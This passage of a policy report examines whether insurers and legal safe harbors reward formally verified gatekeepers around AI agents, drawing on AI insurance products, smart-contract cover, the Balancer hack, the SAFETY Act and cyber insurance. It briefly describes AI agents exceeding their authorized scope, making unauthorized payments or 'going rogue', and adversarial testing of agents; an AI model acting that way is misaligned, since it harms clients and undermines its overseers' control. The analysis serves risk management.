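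AI insurers already face the same problem with AI models. Leung and colleagues argue that dependence on a few model providers is the one AI risk that is a new kind of risk for insurers, because a faulty update could bring claims from every business that uses the model at once. They found no insurance product that covers the accumulated loss. Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that the reinsurance broker also warns that such losses are hard to model.

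A verified gatekeeper could reduce the risk of many claims arriving at once. A proof that holds for any model, like the one for PocketFlow, still holds after the provider ships a faulty update. If thousands of agents proposed bad payments on the same morning, the gatekeepers would block the ones outside the limits. The insurer would still depend on shared software, but that software would be a small program that seldom changes instead of a model that changes every few months. For an insurer worried about accumulation, this protection could be worth more than the fall in average claims, and the formula at the start of this section doesn't count it.

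### What cover for smart contracts costs

The closest thing to a test of this theory is the market for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Specialist companies routinely sell formal verification of these programs, most big losses become public, and several organizations sell cover against hacks. Discounts for proofs should therefore be more likely here than in any other market.

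The most established seller is Nexus Mutual, a member-owned fund that isn't strictly an insurer because its payouts are legally discretionary. Nexus Mutual's *DeFi Insurance* puts its lowest price at about 0.12% of the covered sum per year, and its total payouts since 2019 at more than $18.5 million. Members put up capital behind particular protocols (sets of smart contracts that offer a service such as lending), and managers set a minimum price for each. The price rises by 0.2 percentage points for every 1% of capacity that a buyer takes up, then falls back by 0.5 percentage points a day. Nexus Mutual's pricing rules contain no term for verification.

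That was partly deliberate. In *Smart contract cover pricing algorithm*, a forum post about an earlier version, the designers wanted as few factors as possible, so the price would depend only on how much capital members had staked on a protocol. It would fall from perhaps 25% a year to 1.3% as the stake grew, and members could build their own risk models in private. A manager today could accept a lower price for verified code, but the mutual publishes no such discount.

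Nexus Mutual's *Lower Price, Same Industry Leading Cover* announces prices of 0.11% to 0.81% a year for 11 "battle-tested" protocols, after the mutual allowed prices below 1%. It attributes the lower prices to the protocols' track record and an in-house actuarial model, and doesn't mention formal verification. That fits the credibility argument, since underwriters know how to weigh years of survival as evidence. On $10 million of cover, a fall from 1% to 0.11% saves $89,000 a year. But the buyers are mainly people and funds with money deposited in a protocol, so the developers who would pay for a proof benefit only if cheaper cover attracts more deposits.

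Sherlock, a security company, offers cover to the developers themselves for code it has audited. Its published scoring table assigns one point to each medium-severity flaw found and five to each high-severity flaw, with a multiplier for the type of audit. Code that scores zero qualifies for $500,000 of cover, and code that scores 30 or more qualifies for $1,000. The table doesn't list formal verification, but it can help indirectly. For example, one high-severity and two medium-severity flaws in a collaborative audit score 10.5 points, which qualifies the code for $100,000. If the developers had found and fixed the high-severity flaw while attempting a proof before the audit, the code would score 3 points and qualify for $200,000.

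The table sets the amount of cover, not its price, which Sherlock says depends on the limit, the scope and the risk. The amounts are also small. The Block's *Crypto auditor Sherlock to pay out $4.5 million to Euler Finance* reports that Sherlock agreed to cover about 2% of the $197 million stolen from a protocol it had examined. Its maximum is now $500,000, and a developer with hundreds of millions of dollars in its contracts is unlikely to pay for a proof to get better terms on that amount.

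### How verified smart contracts have fared

An insurer would want to compare losses per dollar held in verified and unverified contracts. The published loss figures separate protocols only by whether they were audited, and those figures conflict. Beyer (2026), in *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, counted 218 incidents between January 2022 and March 2026, with losses of about $7.76 billion. Protocols with at least one public audit suffered 105 of the incidents and about 55% of the losses. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a verification tool, quotes the security firm Halborn's figure of 10.8% for audited protocols' share of losses in the 100 largest hacks from 2014 to 2024.

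The two lists cover different years and incidents. Beyer's yearly totals add up only if the audited group includes the $1.44 billion theft from Bybit, which was a phishing attack that no code audit would have caught. Without Bybit the audited share is still about 45%, so including it explains little of the gap. *ESBMC* treats Halborn's figure as support for formal verification, but the figure is about audits. It also doesn't account for how much of the money audited protocols held. Having 55% of the losses would be a good record for them if they held 90% of the money and a bad one if they held 30%.

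Beyer's breakdown by cause is more useful for pricing. Stolen keys and phishing account for about 44% of the losses, and a proof about a contract's code can't prevent either. Proofs are best suited to arithmetic overflows, faulty business logic and reentrancy, in which an outside program calls back into a contract before the contract has updated its records. Together these errors account for about 11% of the losses, or 24% with failures of access control. Nexus Mutual's cover excludes stolen keys and phishing, and without them the 24% becomes about 42% of the remaining losses. A proof therefore matters more to an insurer with narrow cover than to one that insures everything. These estimates are fragile because, as Beyer also found, the eight largest incidents made up half of all losses.

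The best-documented failure of a partly verified protocol is the attack on Balancer, an exchange. On November 3, 2025, attackers drained more than $100 million from it across nine blockchains, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). Three years earlier, the verification company Certora had proved that, in the type of pool the attackers drained, users' balances of the pool's own tokens could never add up to more than the total supply, and that nobody could create new tokens without adding assets.

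Neither property limited what a trader could gain from a swap. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains that the code rounded down the amount a trader asked to receive, so it charged slightly too little. The error was normally negligible, but the attackers first emptied a pool almost completely, which made the error large relative to what was left. They then repeated tiny swaps until the pool's tokens were badly mispriced. Certora had also simplified the pool's mathematics to make the proofs manageable, and it concedes that this can hide small rounding errors. It names two properties that would have exposed the bug, one of which is that swapping a token for another and back never yields a profit.

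An underwriter who gave Balancer a discount for being "formally verified" would have made an expensive mistake. One who checked which claims the two proven properties ruled out would have given only a small discount, because theft through mispriced swaps was still possible. The failures were also correlated. rekt.news' *Balancer* counts 27 copies of the software that inherited the flaw, and says the first copycat attack came 53 minutes after the original. An insurer covering several copies could have received all the claims in one day.

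In another case, attackers stole $292 million from Kelp DAO even though the contract's code worked as designed. According to Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, the attackers compromised the only outside signer the contract relied on to approve transfers, and the contract then released the funds. A proof would have listed an honest signer among its assumptions, and an underwriter reading that list might have asked why the contract relied on only one.

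Two cases can't show whether verified contracts are safer on average, since contracts that nobody robs don't make the news. But they do suggest why sellers of cover haven't published a discount for verification as such. A contract can be called "verified" whether the property proved about it is trivial or thorough, and it takes an expert to tell which.

### Insurance that pays on measured performance

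Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has sold a different kind of cover since 2018. Under its aiSure product, an AI vendor guarantees its customers a certain level of performance, and Munich Re pays for their losses if the system falls short. The insurer Mosaic now offers this cover too, up to €15 million. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* gives examples of thresholds, such as a fraud detector that catches at least 98% of fraudulent transactions. The policy states the threshold and outcome data show whether the system met it, so customers don't have to prove that the vendor was careless. If the detector faced 10,000 fraudulent payments of $500 each and missed 300, that would be 100 more than the guarantee allows, and a policy that covers the excess would pay $50,000.

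Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the premium depends on the model's quality and stability, which the insurer estimates from past performance. This makes up for the lack of claims data, because a detector that handles thousands of transactions a day soon has a long record even if nobody files a claim. A gatekeeper could build a similar record by logging every payment it blocks. The log would show an insurer how many bad payments the agent proposes, though it would miss any that bypassed the gatekeeper.

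A vendor could offer the same sort of guarantee for a proven property, for example that no payment will exceed the client's limit. Breaches would be easy to verify but too rare for past performance to be much of a guide to the risk, so the insurer would have to base the price largely on the proof and its assumptions. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* describes something similar for differential privacy, a training method that adds random noise so that one person's data can affect a model's output only within a proven bound. The paper says that Munich Re can insure models trained this way based on the probability of a violation. It doesn't give a price, and it notes that the mathematical definition may not match what the law means by personal information.

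According to the same paper, Munich Re may pause its cover, move the threshold or change the price if the underlying model gets worse. An insurer could drop that clause for losses that a gatekeeper rules out whatever the model does. A vendor whose customers want uninterrupted cover might value this more than a discount.

A guarantee is a promise in a contract, so a safe harbor against negligence claims needn't cancel it. A legislature could give the bill-paying firm the broad safe harbor on condition that it sells its clients an insured guarantee against payments outside their limits. About $30,000 of harm from such payments remains after verification, and insuring all of it would cost $50,000. The firm would still save $283,333 a year, enough to pay for the gatekeeper, and its clients would recover those losses in full. But this works only if the insurer is convinced. At Z = 0.2 the guarantee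 would cost $410,000, and the firm would verify only if Z were above about 0.93.

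## What AI insurers cover, exclude and ask for

An insurer can give a premium credit only on a policy that covers AI, and many American insurers are preparing to stop covering it. Others have started selling policies written specifically for AI. These insurers judge their customers mainly by tests and documents, and none appears to have announced a discount for formal verification.

### The standard exclusions

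The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Insurers can attach them to general liability insurance, the basic policy that protects a business when outsiders sue it over injuries or damage. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three forms. CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for a business's products and completed work.

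More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). CSIS also cites an April report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Insurers that file for exclusions or have them approved don't necessarily add them to their policies. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use the exclusion it filed. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer whom Jergler interviewed, expects insurers to start using the exclusions soon, but nobody will know how widely they are used until businesses renew their policies.

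Some insurers want to go further than ISO. W.R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose cover merely because the person suing it alleged that AI was involved. Other insurers still cover AI losses, but only up to a small fraction of the policy's overall limit.

In the boiler case, CG 40 47 would probably leave the management company without cover for the tenant's burns if its agent ran on a language model. The company could argue that the injury arose from a faulty sensor rather than from AI, but it would then be in a dispute with its own insurer while the tenant sued it. The published description of the form mentions no exception for verified systems, so using a gatekeeper probably wouldn't restore the cover.

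The ISO forms would matter less to the firm that sells the bill-paying agent, because the agent's mistakes cost clients money, and general liability policies rarely cover purely financial losses. The firm would rely on errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional or technical services. Insurers are filing AI exclusions for those policies too. If the firm's insurer had been too skeptical of verification to pass on much of the saving from it, an exclusion could strengthen the firm's reason to verify, because the firm would then keep the full saving. This assumes the firm has enough money to pay the claims itself.

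Losing its insurance could also cost the firm clients. CSIS notes that business customers routinely refuse to work with suppliers who can't prove they have cover. Suppose the firm earns $300,000 a year from such clients, and an insurer will cover it only if it has a verified gatekeeper. The $250,000 gatekeeper would then be worth buying without any discount, so making a proof a condition of cover could be a much stronger incentive than a premium credit. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe smaller AI vendors adopting ordinary safeguards because insurers require them and the vendors need insurance to win large contracts. Dattani and Kvist have an interest in this argument because they co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells such insurance.

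### Nine criteria of insurability

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, applied them to generative AI.

| Criterion | Main problem with generative AI | Failed? |
|---|---|---|
| Random losses | Without systematic validation, it is hard to tell whether failures are random | No |
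| Maximum possible loss | One fault could disrupt many businesses | Yes |
| Average loss | Fines and damage to reputation can be very large | Yes |
| Loss frequency | Insurers have little data so far | No |
| Information asymmetry | Insurers can't easily see how well customers manage the risk | Yes |
| Adequate premiums | Uncertainty may make cover too expensive for small businesses | No |
| Acceptable limits | Insurers hesitate to offer large amounts of cover | No |
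| Public policy | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unacceptable | No |
| Legality | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing | No |

The Geneva Association calls these ratings subjective and intends them as a basis for discussion. CSIS reports them inconsistently. Its opening list of judgments says that AI fails on maximum loss, loss frequency and information asymmetry, but its detailed discussion correctly names average loss instead of loss frequency. The association's own summary in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) lists the same three problems as that discussion, and the full report expects losses to become frequent enough for insurance in the medium term. This is encouraging for proofs, because an insurer with frequent claims soon learns whether gatekeepers work.

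For some risks, a proof could help with all three failures. Suppose 100 clients each keep $2 million in the account their agent uses, and a flaw in the AI model lets an attacker empty every account. The worst-case loss is $200 million. If verified gatekeepers limit each client's payments to $20,000 a day, and every client checks its account within five days, the worst-case loss would fall to $10 million. No client could lose more than $100,000, so the average loss would likely fall too. These limits would fail if the attacker found a way around the gatekeepers.

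A proof also reduces information asymmetry, because an insurer can rerun the proof checker instead of relying on the customer's description of its safeguards. The insurer would still need logs showing that the gatekeeper was running. The Geneva Association suggests that insurers require measures such as model audits, third-party certification, regular reporting and restrictions on use. A verified gatekeeper is a restriction on use that an insurer can check, although the association doesn't list formal proof.

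Many AI losses don't come from actions a gatekeeper could block. To show how widely losses vary, CSIS cites Air Canada's loss of 812 Canadian dollars over its chatbot and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A payment gatekeeper would not have prevented either one. An insurer can also learn little about a particular product from this range, because covering payment agents doesn't require knowing the average size of a copyright settlement.

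### Policies written for AI

Several young companies specialize in AI cover. Armilla, a Canadian company, sells policies on behalf of insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, according to Lloyd's profile *Armilla AI*. Its policies cover algorithmic errors, false statements by AI models, and model drift, which is a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. Testudo offers protection to businesses whose generative AI causes harm, according to S&P Global. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports that AIUC covers AI vendors and their customers for losses of up to $50 million when an agent fails. Munich Re's performance cover is also part of this specialist market, where CSIS puts the top limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

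Frontier developers can buy more cover, but they face larger claims. CSIS cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million in cover, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A premium credit from a captive would be worth little, since the money would stay within the group, except on any risk the captive passed on to outside reinsurers.

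Developers also leave much of the risk with deployers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid it in the previous 12 months, although it separately protects customers against intellectual property claims. If the bill-paying firm spends $60,000 a year on OpenAI's models, it can recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI, even if a model's error causes a much larger loss. Deployers therefore have more reason than developers to buy insurance against an agent's mistakes, and they would often be the ones to install a gatekeeper.

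In November 2026, the insurer Cowbell announced a separate AI policy for small and medium-sized American businesses. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) presents it as a response to losses that ordinary policies leave out as the ISO exclusions spread. Sales are due to start on January 1, 2027 (Insurance Journal, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026). The policy pays after an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authorized scope, acting without a required approval or failing to operate within established controls. A gatekeeper could prevent many of these incidents, but usually not the inaccurate outputs and algorithmic discrimination that the definition also includes.

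On December 2, another insurer, Coalition, announced additions to its existing policies. Insurance Journal's *Coalition Unveils New Affirmative AI Coverage Endorsements* (2026) explains that the additions confirm cover for technology companies whose AI makes errors while serving a customer, and for businesses that publish AI-generated content. They also add cover for some penalties under AI regulations, and for the bill when attackers hijack a company's AI account. Coalition argues that insurers should cover AI explicitly in ordinary cyber and technology policies instead of in a separate AI policy.

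The announcements don't give limits or full policy terms, so the table shows only how the policies would probably apply to the two running examples.

| Policy | Would it pay for the tenant's burns? | Would it pay for a client's loss from an unauthorized payment? |
|---|---|---|
| General liability without an AI exclusion | Probably | Probably not |
| General liability with CG 40 47 | Probably not | Probably not |
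| Cowbell's AI policy | Possibly, if the management company buys it | Possibly, if the client buys it |
| Coalition's technology policy with the AI addition | Probably not | Probably, if the firm selling the agent buys it |

If clients buy their own insurance from Cowbell, they get any discount for a verified gatekeeper, and the firm that paid for the proof has to recover the money by charging higher fees.

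The startup Harbor comes closest to selling a gatekeeper and insurance together. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Running the blocking software would also let Harbor collect data that other insurers lack. Nothing suggests that Harbor has formally verified that software.

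### How AIUC ties cover to tests

AIUC offers the clearest example of an insurer rewarding safety work. It launched in 2025 with its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, which has more than 50 controls. Getting certified and insured involves these steps:

1. The vendor chooses which agent to certify. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, vendors with several agents usually start with the riskiest.
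2. AIUC examines the vendor's policies, technical documents, safeguards and testing procedures, and helps the vendor fix any gaps.
3. AIUC tests the agent by trying to make it fail. Sensiba, an auditing firm, says this involves thousands of adversarial prompts.
4. An auditor accredited by AIUC and chosen by the vendor collects evidence and writes a report. Sensiba says the auditor must review the code, configuration and logs of the agent in use. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* also lists governance, policies and processes.
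5. AIUC issues the certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance says the assessment usually takes four to eight weeks.
6. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and an auditor repeats the audit every year.
7. The results affect whether the vendor can get insurance and how much it costs, as Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025) explains.

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company to obtain a policy based on this certificate. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* says the certification included more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. Interviewed for Goldman's *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (2025), AIUC's chief executive, Kvist, compared the certificate to airbags and anti-lock brakes, which earn drivers cheaper car insurance. Kvist said agents that pass could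 get better terms, but gave no figure for the discount.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Zeltser points out several weaknesses in the standard and how it is certified. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so vendors have a lot of freedom over what to include. Vendors also choose their auditors, which is the same problem Weil sees with IVOs. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC directly. That is a better safeguard than most certifiers have, but Coverager reports that other insurers back the policies, so AIUC may bear only part of those losses.

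Even thousands of tests provide limited evidence about rare failures. Suppose an agent makes 30 bad payments in every 100,000. It would have a 22% chance of passing all 5,000 tests if they were a random sample of its ordinary work. Adversarial tests are harder than ordinary work and should find known weaknesses sooner. A proof about payment limits doesn't depend on sampling, but tests are still needed for problems like false statements.

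### Whether insurers reward proofs

No AI insurer appears to require formal proof or to advertise a discount for it. AIUC asks for tests, technical safeguards and documents. CSIS reports that underwriters at the insurer Beazley ask applicants structured questions about how they govern AI, and Munich Re looks mainly at how well a model has performed. Munich Re comes closest to an exception because it is willing to insure models trained with differential privacy, but it doesn't appear to ask for a computer-checked proof that the vendor's software applies the method correctly. An underwriter could still count a proof in an applicant's favor without announcing it.

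Insurers may not yet know enough about their customers to use proofs. In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the market and found that insurers collected little information about customers' use of AI. An insurer that doesn't know whether a customer uses an AI agent can't adjust the premium to reflect a gatekeeper around it.

A vendor could submit a verified gatekeeper as evidence for AIUC-1, which covers unauthorized actions by agents, but there is no sign that it would get more credit than an unverified gatekeeper that passed the same tests. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists tests for harmful and out-of-scope outputs at least every three months. The vendor would still have to go through these, since a proof about payments would not cover most harmful outputs. Zeltser notes that documents alone can be enough for some other controls, which depend on judgment.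 A vendor that wants the certificate at the lowest cost therefore has little reason to produce a proof.

AIUC could change this without waiting for claims data. For example, it could require a verified gatekeeper for its highest coverage limits on agents that move money. It could also reduce its testing of payment limits when a vendor changes its AI model, if the proof holds for any model. Reduced testing would save the vendor less than a premium discount, but AIUC could offer it without first estimating how much a proof lowers claims.

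The money available for discounts may also be small. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six countries. More than 90% said they needed AI cover, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. The association calls this willingness surprisingly high and advises caution. If a company spends $500,000 a year on insurance and pays 10% more for AI cover, even a 40% discount on that cover saves it only $20,000. That might pay for part of a small gatekeeper that many companies share, but not for one like the bill-paying firm's.

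### The dispute over insurability

CSIS warns that insurers' withdrawal could seriously slow the use of AI, because many businesses won't take on activities they can't insure. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, consider fears about insurability exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that policies already cover much AI liability without mentioning it, which insurers call silent cover. They also expect policies that name AI to grow as cyber insurance did, which became a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They would consider each kind of liability separately, because trouble insuring one needn't affect the others.

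Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* cites a report that silent cover accounts for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risks. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, argued against broad exclusions in October 2026 and said there had been "very limited claim activity to date". Another Marsh executive, Nick Studer, said most AI risks were either versions of familiar ones or exposed gaps in existing policies, and he wasn't sure that any were unique to AI. Marsh makes money by arranging insurance, so it has a financial interest in insurers continuing to sell it.

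But the new exclusions remove silent cover, so Abraham and Sharkey's first argument will weaken if insurers use them widely. CSIS cites figures from Testudo, which sells AI insurance, that American lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 137% between 2024 and 2025. AI agents can also do damage using access that their owners gave them, and *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that such cases are making it less clear what insurers count as a hack under cyber policies.

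One of CSIS's main pieces of evidence that insurers are retreating from AI risk is weaker than it looks. CSIS counts 112 combinations of AI risk and insurance type in a table from the Geneva Association's report, of which about 80% show no standard cover. But many of those combinations were never likely to have cover, such as employment insurance for patent infringement. The Geneva Association also adapted the table from an analysis that the broker Aon published in 2023, long before the ISO exclusions took effect.

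Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded that the market is sorting AI risks by type instead of simply growing or shrinking. They relied on insurers' public statements, which may describe more generous cover than the policies provide.

Within a month, Cowbell and Coalition both moved toward covering AI explicitly, one with a separate policy and the other in its existing ones. Their announcements support Abraham and Sharkey's prediction for ordinary business risks. Nobody yet knows how readily the insurers will pay claims, and the policies don't address the much larger claims that frontier developers face.

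Even if Abraham and Sharkey are right about insurability, that may not help verification much. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re as saying that general liability insurers do not currently "model, underwrite, or price AI risks". A company with silent cover therefore pays the same premium whether or not it has a gatekeeper. If exclusions push companies into policies like Cowbell's, insurers will have to price AI risk, and a company with a proof could then use it to negotiate its premium.

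## What safe harbors and insurance discounts have done in other fields

A reward for safety is worth offering only if it persuades people to take a precaution they would otherwise skip and the precaution prevents harm. Governments and insurers have tried such rewards for anti-terrorism equipment, data security, roofs and car brakes. The evidence is fairly good for roofs and brakes, disputed for data security insurance, and almost nonexistent for the two safe harbors, which cover anti-terrorism equipment and data security.

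### A liability cap for anti-terrorism technology

Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002 to encourage companies to develop and sell anti-terrorism technology. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decides which products qualify for the act's liability protections. In its final rule implementing the act, DHS (2006) called these protections "critical incentives" for such technology.

There are two levels of protection. For the first, called designation, a seller must show that its product works, in operational tests or in past use. According to *SAFETY Act*, a guide by the insurance broker Petrone Risk, designation caps the seller's liability, moves any lawsuit to federal court and rules out punitive damages, which courts add to punish a defendant. The seller must buy liability insurance up to the cap.

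The second level is certification, which requires DHS to find that the product performs as intended, meets the seller's own specifications and is safe to use, according to CustomsMobile's *Safety Act Block Designation/Certification* (2009). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulations to Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2006) also provide for a government contractor defense, which normally protects companies that built something to the government's specifications. This defense comes close to immunity for a certified seller that was honest with DHS.

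Suppose DHS caps a scanner company's liability at $20 million, and a court would otherwise have ordered the company to pay $500 million after an attack. The insurer pays $20 million, and the victims have to seek the other $480 million from other sources. But the company knows in advance the most it could owe, and an insurer with $20 million at stake has a reason to check the scanner. The broad safe harbor in the bill-paying example left no insurer with that kind of stake and reason to check.

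DHS has approved products steadily. FCW's *DHS approved 65 technologies under Safety Act* (2009) counts 240 awards by the end of 2008, including 67 in 2007 and 65 in 2008. HSToday put the total at more than 1,000 after 15 years of approvals. If the two counts use the same definition, DHS approved roughly 75 products a year in the later period, slightly more than in 2007.

The total number of approvals doesn't show that the program succeeded in encouraging innovation, although HSToday calls it a testament to that success. A seller can qualify through past use, so some of these products were probably on sale before they had any protection. The counts also don't show how many products exist because of the act, or whether any of them stopped an attack.

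DHS has warned that a growing number of applications lack the information it needs to judge whether the technology is effective. A machine-checked proof could simplify one part of DHS's review, the finding that a product meets its specifications. DHS would still have to decide whether a product that meets them is useful against terrorists.

### Ohio's defense for data security

The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a 2018 law, gives businesses an affirmative defense against tort claims that blame a theft of personal data on poor security. To qualify, a business must write, maintain and follow a security program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as NIST's or the Center for Internet Security's. It doesn't need approval in advance. How extensive the program must be depends on the business's size and resources, the sensitivity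 of its data and the cost of security tools. When a framework changes, the business has a year to conform to the new version.

*Carrot Beats Stick* (Curtiss, 2026) traces Ohio's Data Protection Act to a 2012 data breach at the insurer Nationwide. Five years of investigations and settlement talks did not establish what "reasonable security" meant. *Ohio's Data Protection Act and/as a Process-Based Approach to "Reasonable" Security* (Ray, 2022) argues that the law in effect defines reasonable security as a process. Under that definition, a company that assesses its risks and follows a recognized plan has acted reasonably, even if hackers still steal its data. A proof is nearly the opposite kind of evidence, because it establishes a property of the software regardless of the process the company followed.

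No one knows whether Ohio's law changed anything. In Government Technology's *Carrot or Stick?*, apparently from 2022, Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security said it was unclear how many companies were improving their security in response. Sager had reason to be optimistic, because the center's controls are on Ohio's list. Bob Hackett, a state senator who co-sponsored the law, didn't know of any court case that had tested the defense, but suggested that the law might be discouraging people from suing. In January 2026 Curtiss still described the impact of such laws as "yet to be seen", but relied on the same article for the lack of court tests. The law doesn't require businesses to register, so the state can't count the ones that rely on it, whereas DHS can for the SAFETY Act.

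The defense may save a company too little to notice. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 Ponemon Institute study that put the average breached company's legal costs at $1.07 million. A company with a 5% chance of a breach each year would expect legal costs of $53,500 a year, which is the most the defense could save it. It will usually save less, because the defense doesn't cover contract claims or enforcement by the attorney general, and victims may be able to sue in another state under that state's law. The company also has to pay lawyers to persuade a court that its program was good enough.

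Other states have copied the idea before seeing its results. Curtiss counts five more such laws before 2025, and a 2025 Texas law for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Utah's defense also covers contract claims, but a company loses the defense if it knew about the threat that led to the breach and didn't act in reasonable time. Under a similar rule, the management company in the boiler case would lose its protection because it ignored three warnings.

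Connecticut offers much less. After trial lawyers objected to a full defense, the state protected companies only from punitive damages. Curtiss doubts that so small a benefit will persuade many businesses. Connecticut gives companies six months to adopt a revised framework. Iowa treats a program as large enough if it costs at least as much as the company's calculated maximum probable loss, so a company can pass that part of the test even if it spends the money badly.

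### What cyber insurers asked and how they set prices

Cyber insurance covers the costs of data breaches, ransomware and similar attacks. In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand it. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, the hope at the time was that insurers would learn from claims which safeguards worked and charge companies less for using them, as they do for sprinklers. Insurers would also update their requirements every year, much faster than a regulator could.

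The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little to improve security. Insurers rely mainly on long questionnaires, which ask whether a company encrypts its data, installs software updates regularly and has a plan for responding to attacks. A company can truthfully answer yes to all of these and still be easy to attack, for example because it set up the encryption badly. Most insurers base the price on the company's revenue and industry. A company that improves its security usually sees no change in its premium, which suggests to the company that its insurer places little value on the improvement.

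Small premiums help explain the questionnaires. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts typical cyber premiums at 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit, so $5 million of cover would cost $2,500 to $25,000 a year. An insurer that keeps 40% of the premium has $1,000 to $10,000 for all its expenses and profit, which won't buy much expert inspection of a company's network. Even a 20% discount would save the company only $500 to $5,000 a year.

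Insurers also found it hard to learn which safeguards mattered. Companies didn't report many of the attacks they suffered, and attackers changed their methods whenever defenses improved, so past claims did not predict future ones well. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, some insurers avoided collecting details of incidents because the victims' lawyers might obtain the reports and use them against the insured company.

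### What the claims data show

Trout, who works for the AI insurer AIUC, is more positive about cyber insurers' record on pricing. The main evidence is the loss ratio, or claims paid divided by premiums collected. Insurers usually aim for 40% to 60%. In 2017, the worldwide WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet the industry's loss ratio was 32.4%. Among the insurers that wrote the largest and most complex policies, only the worst-hit few paid out more than they collected between 2015 and 2017, and they typically recovered within a year or two.

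Loss ratios then jumped in 2020 and 2021, and insurers raised their prices sharply. Trout attributes the jump to the pandemic, when the sudden move to remote work left companies exposed. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in ransomware claims to 2019 and 2020, so it probably began before the pandemic. They see the surge as evidence that insurers knew little about predicting or preventing such attacks.

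Loss ratios have since returned to their earlier levels, but this doesn't show that companies became more secure. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million and pays $70 million in claims, a loss ratio of 70%. If it raises prices by 75%, keeps all its customers and pays the same claims, the ratio falls to 40%. Insurers also kept their losses down by excluding or limiting cover for catastrophic attacks, which does not prevent the attacks.

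Trout accepts that the figures are little evidence of whether insurers price each customer's risk accurately, so the two accounts agree on this point. Cyber insurers seem able to charge roughly the right amount in total, which keeps them solvent. But to reward a company for a safeguard, they would have to know how much that company's own risk had fallen.

### Evidence that insurers can improve safety

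The best counterexample from cyber insurance is multi-factor login, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the user's phone. Trout says insurers made it a condition of cover, and Schwarcz and Wolff agree that insurers sometimes require it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* goes further and credits insurers' nervousness about cyber risk with making it an industry mainstay.

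That is plausible, since a company that needs insurance can't easily refuse. But wide adoption of multi-factor login doesn't show how many companies adopted it because of their insurers, since the attacks were also a good reason. It also doesn't show how far losses fell. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that a company may turn on multi-factor login and forget some old accounts, which is where an attacker would look.

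Still, the example suggests that a requirement can work where a discount doesn't. An insurer can require a safeguard just because it believes the safeguard is worth having. It doesn't need to estimate how much the safeguard lowers expected claims, as it would to set a fair discount.

Car insurance offers better measurements. Trout cites a study by Jin and Vasserman of American drivers who let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount. They were already safer than average before signing up, and became 30% safer when monitored. Comparing them only with other drivers would therefore overstate the effect of monitoring. The same problem would arise with verified software, since careful companies are probably the first to verify.

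### Anti-lock brakes

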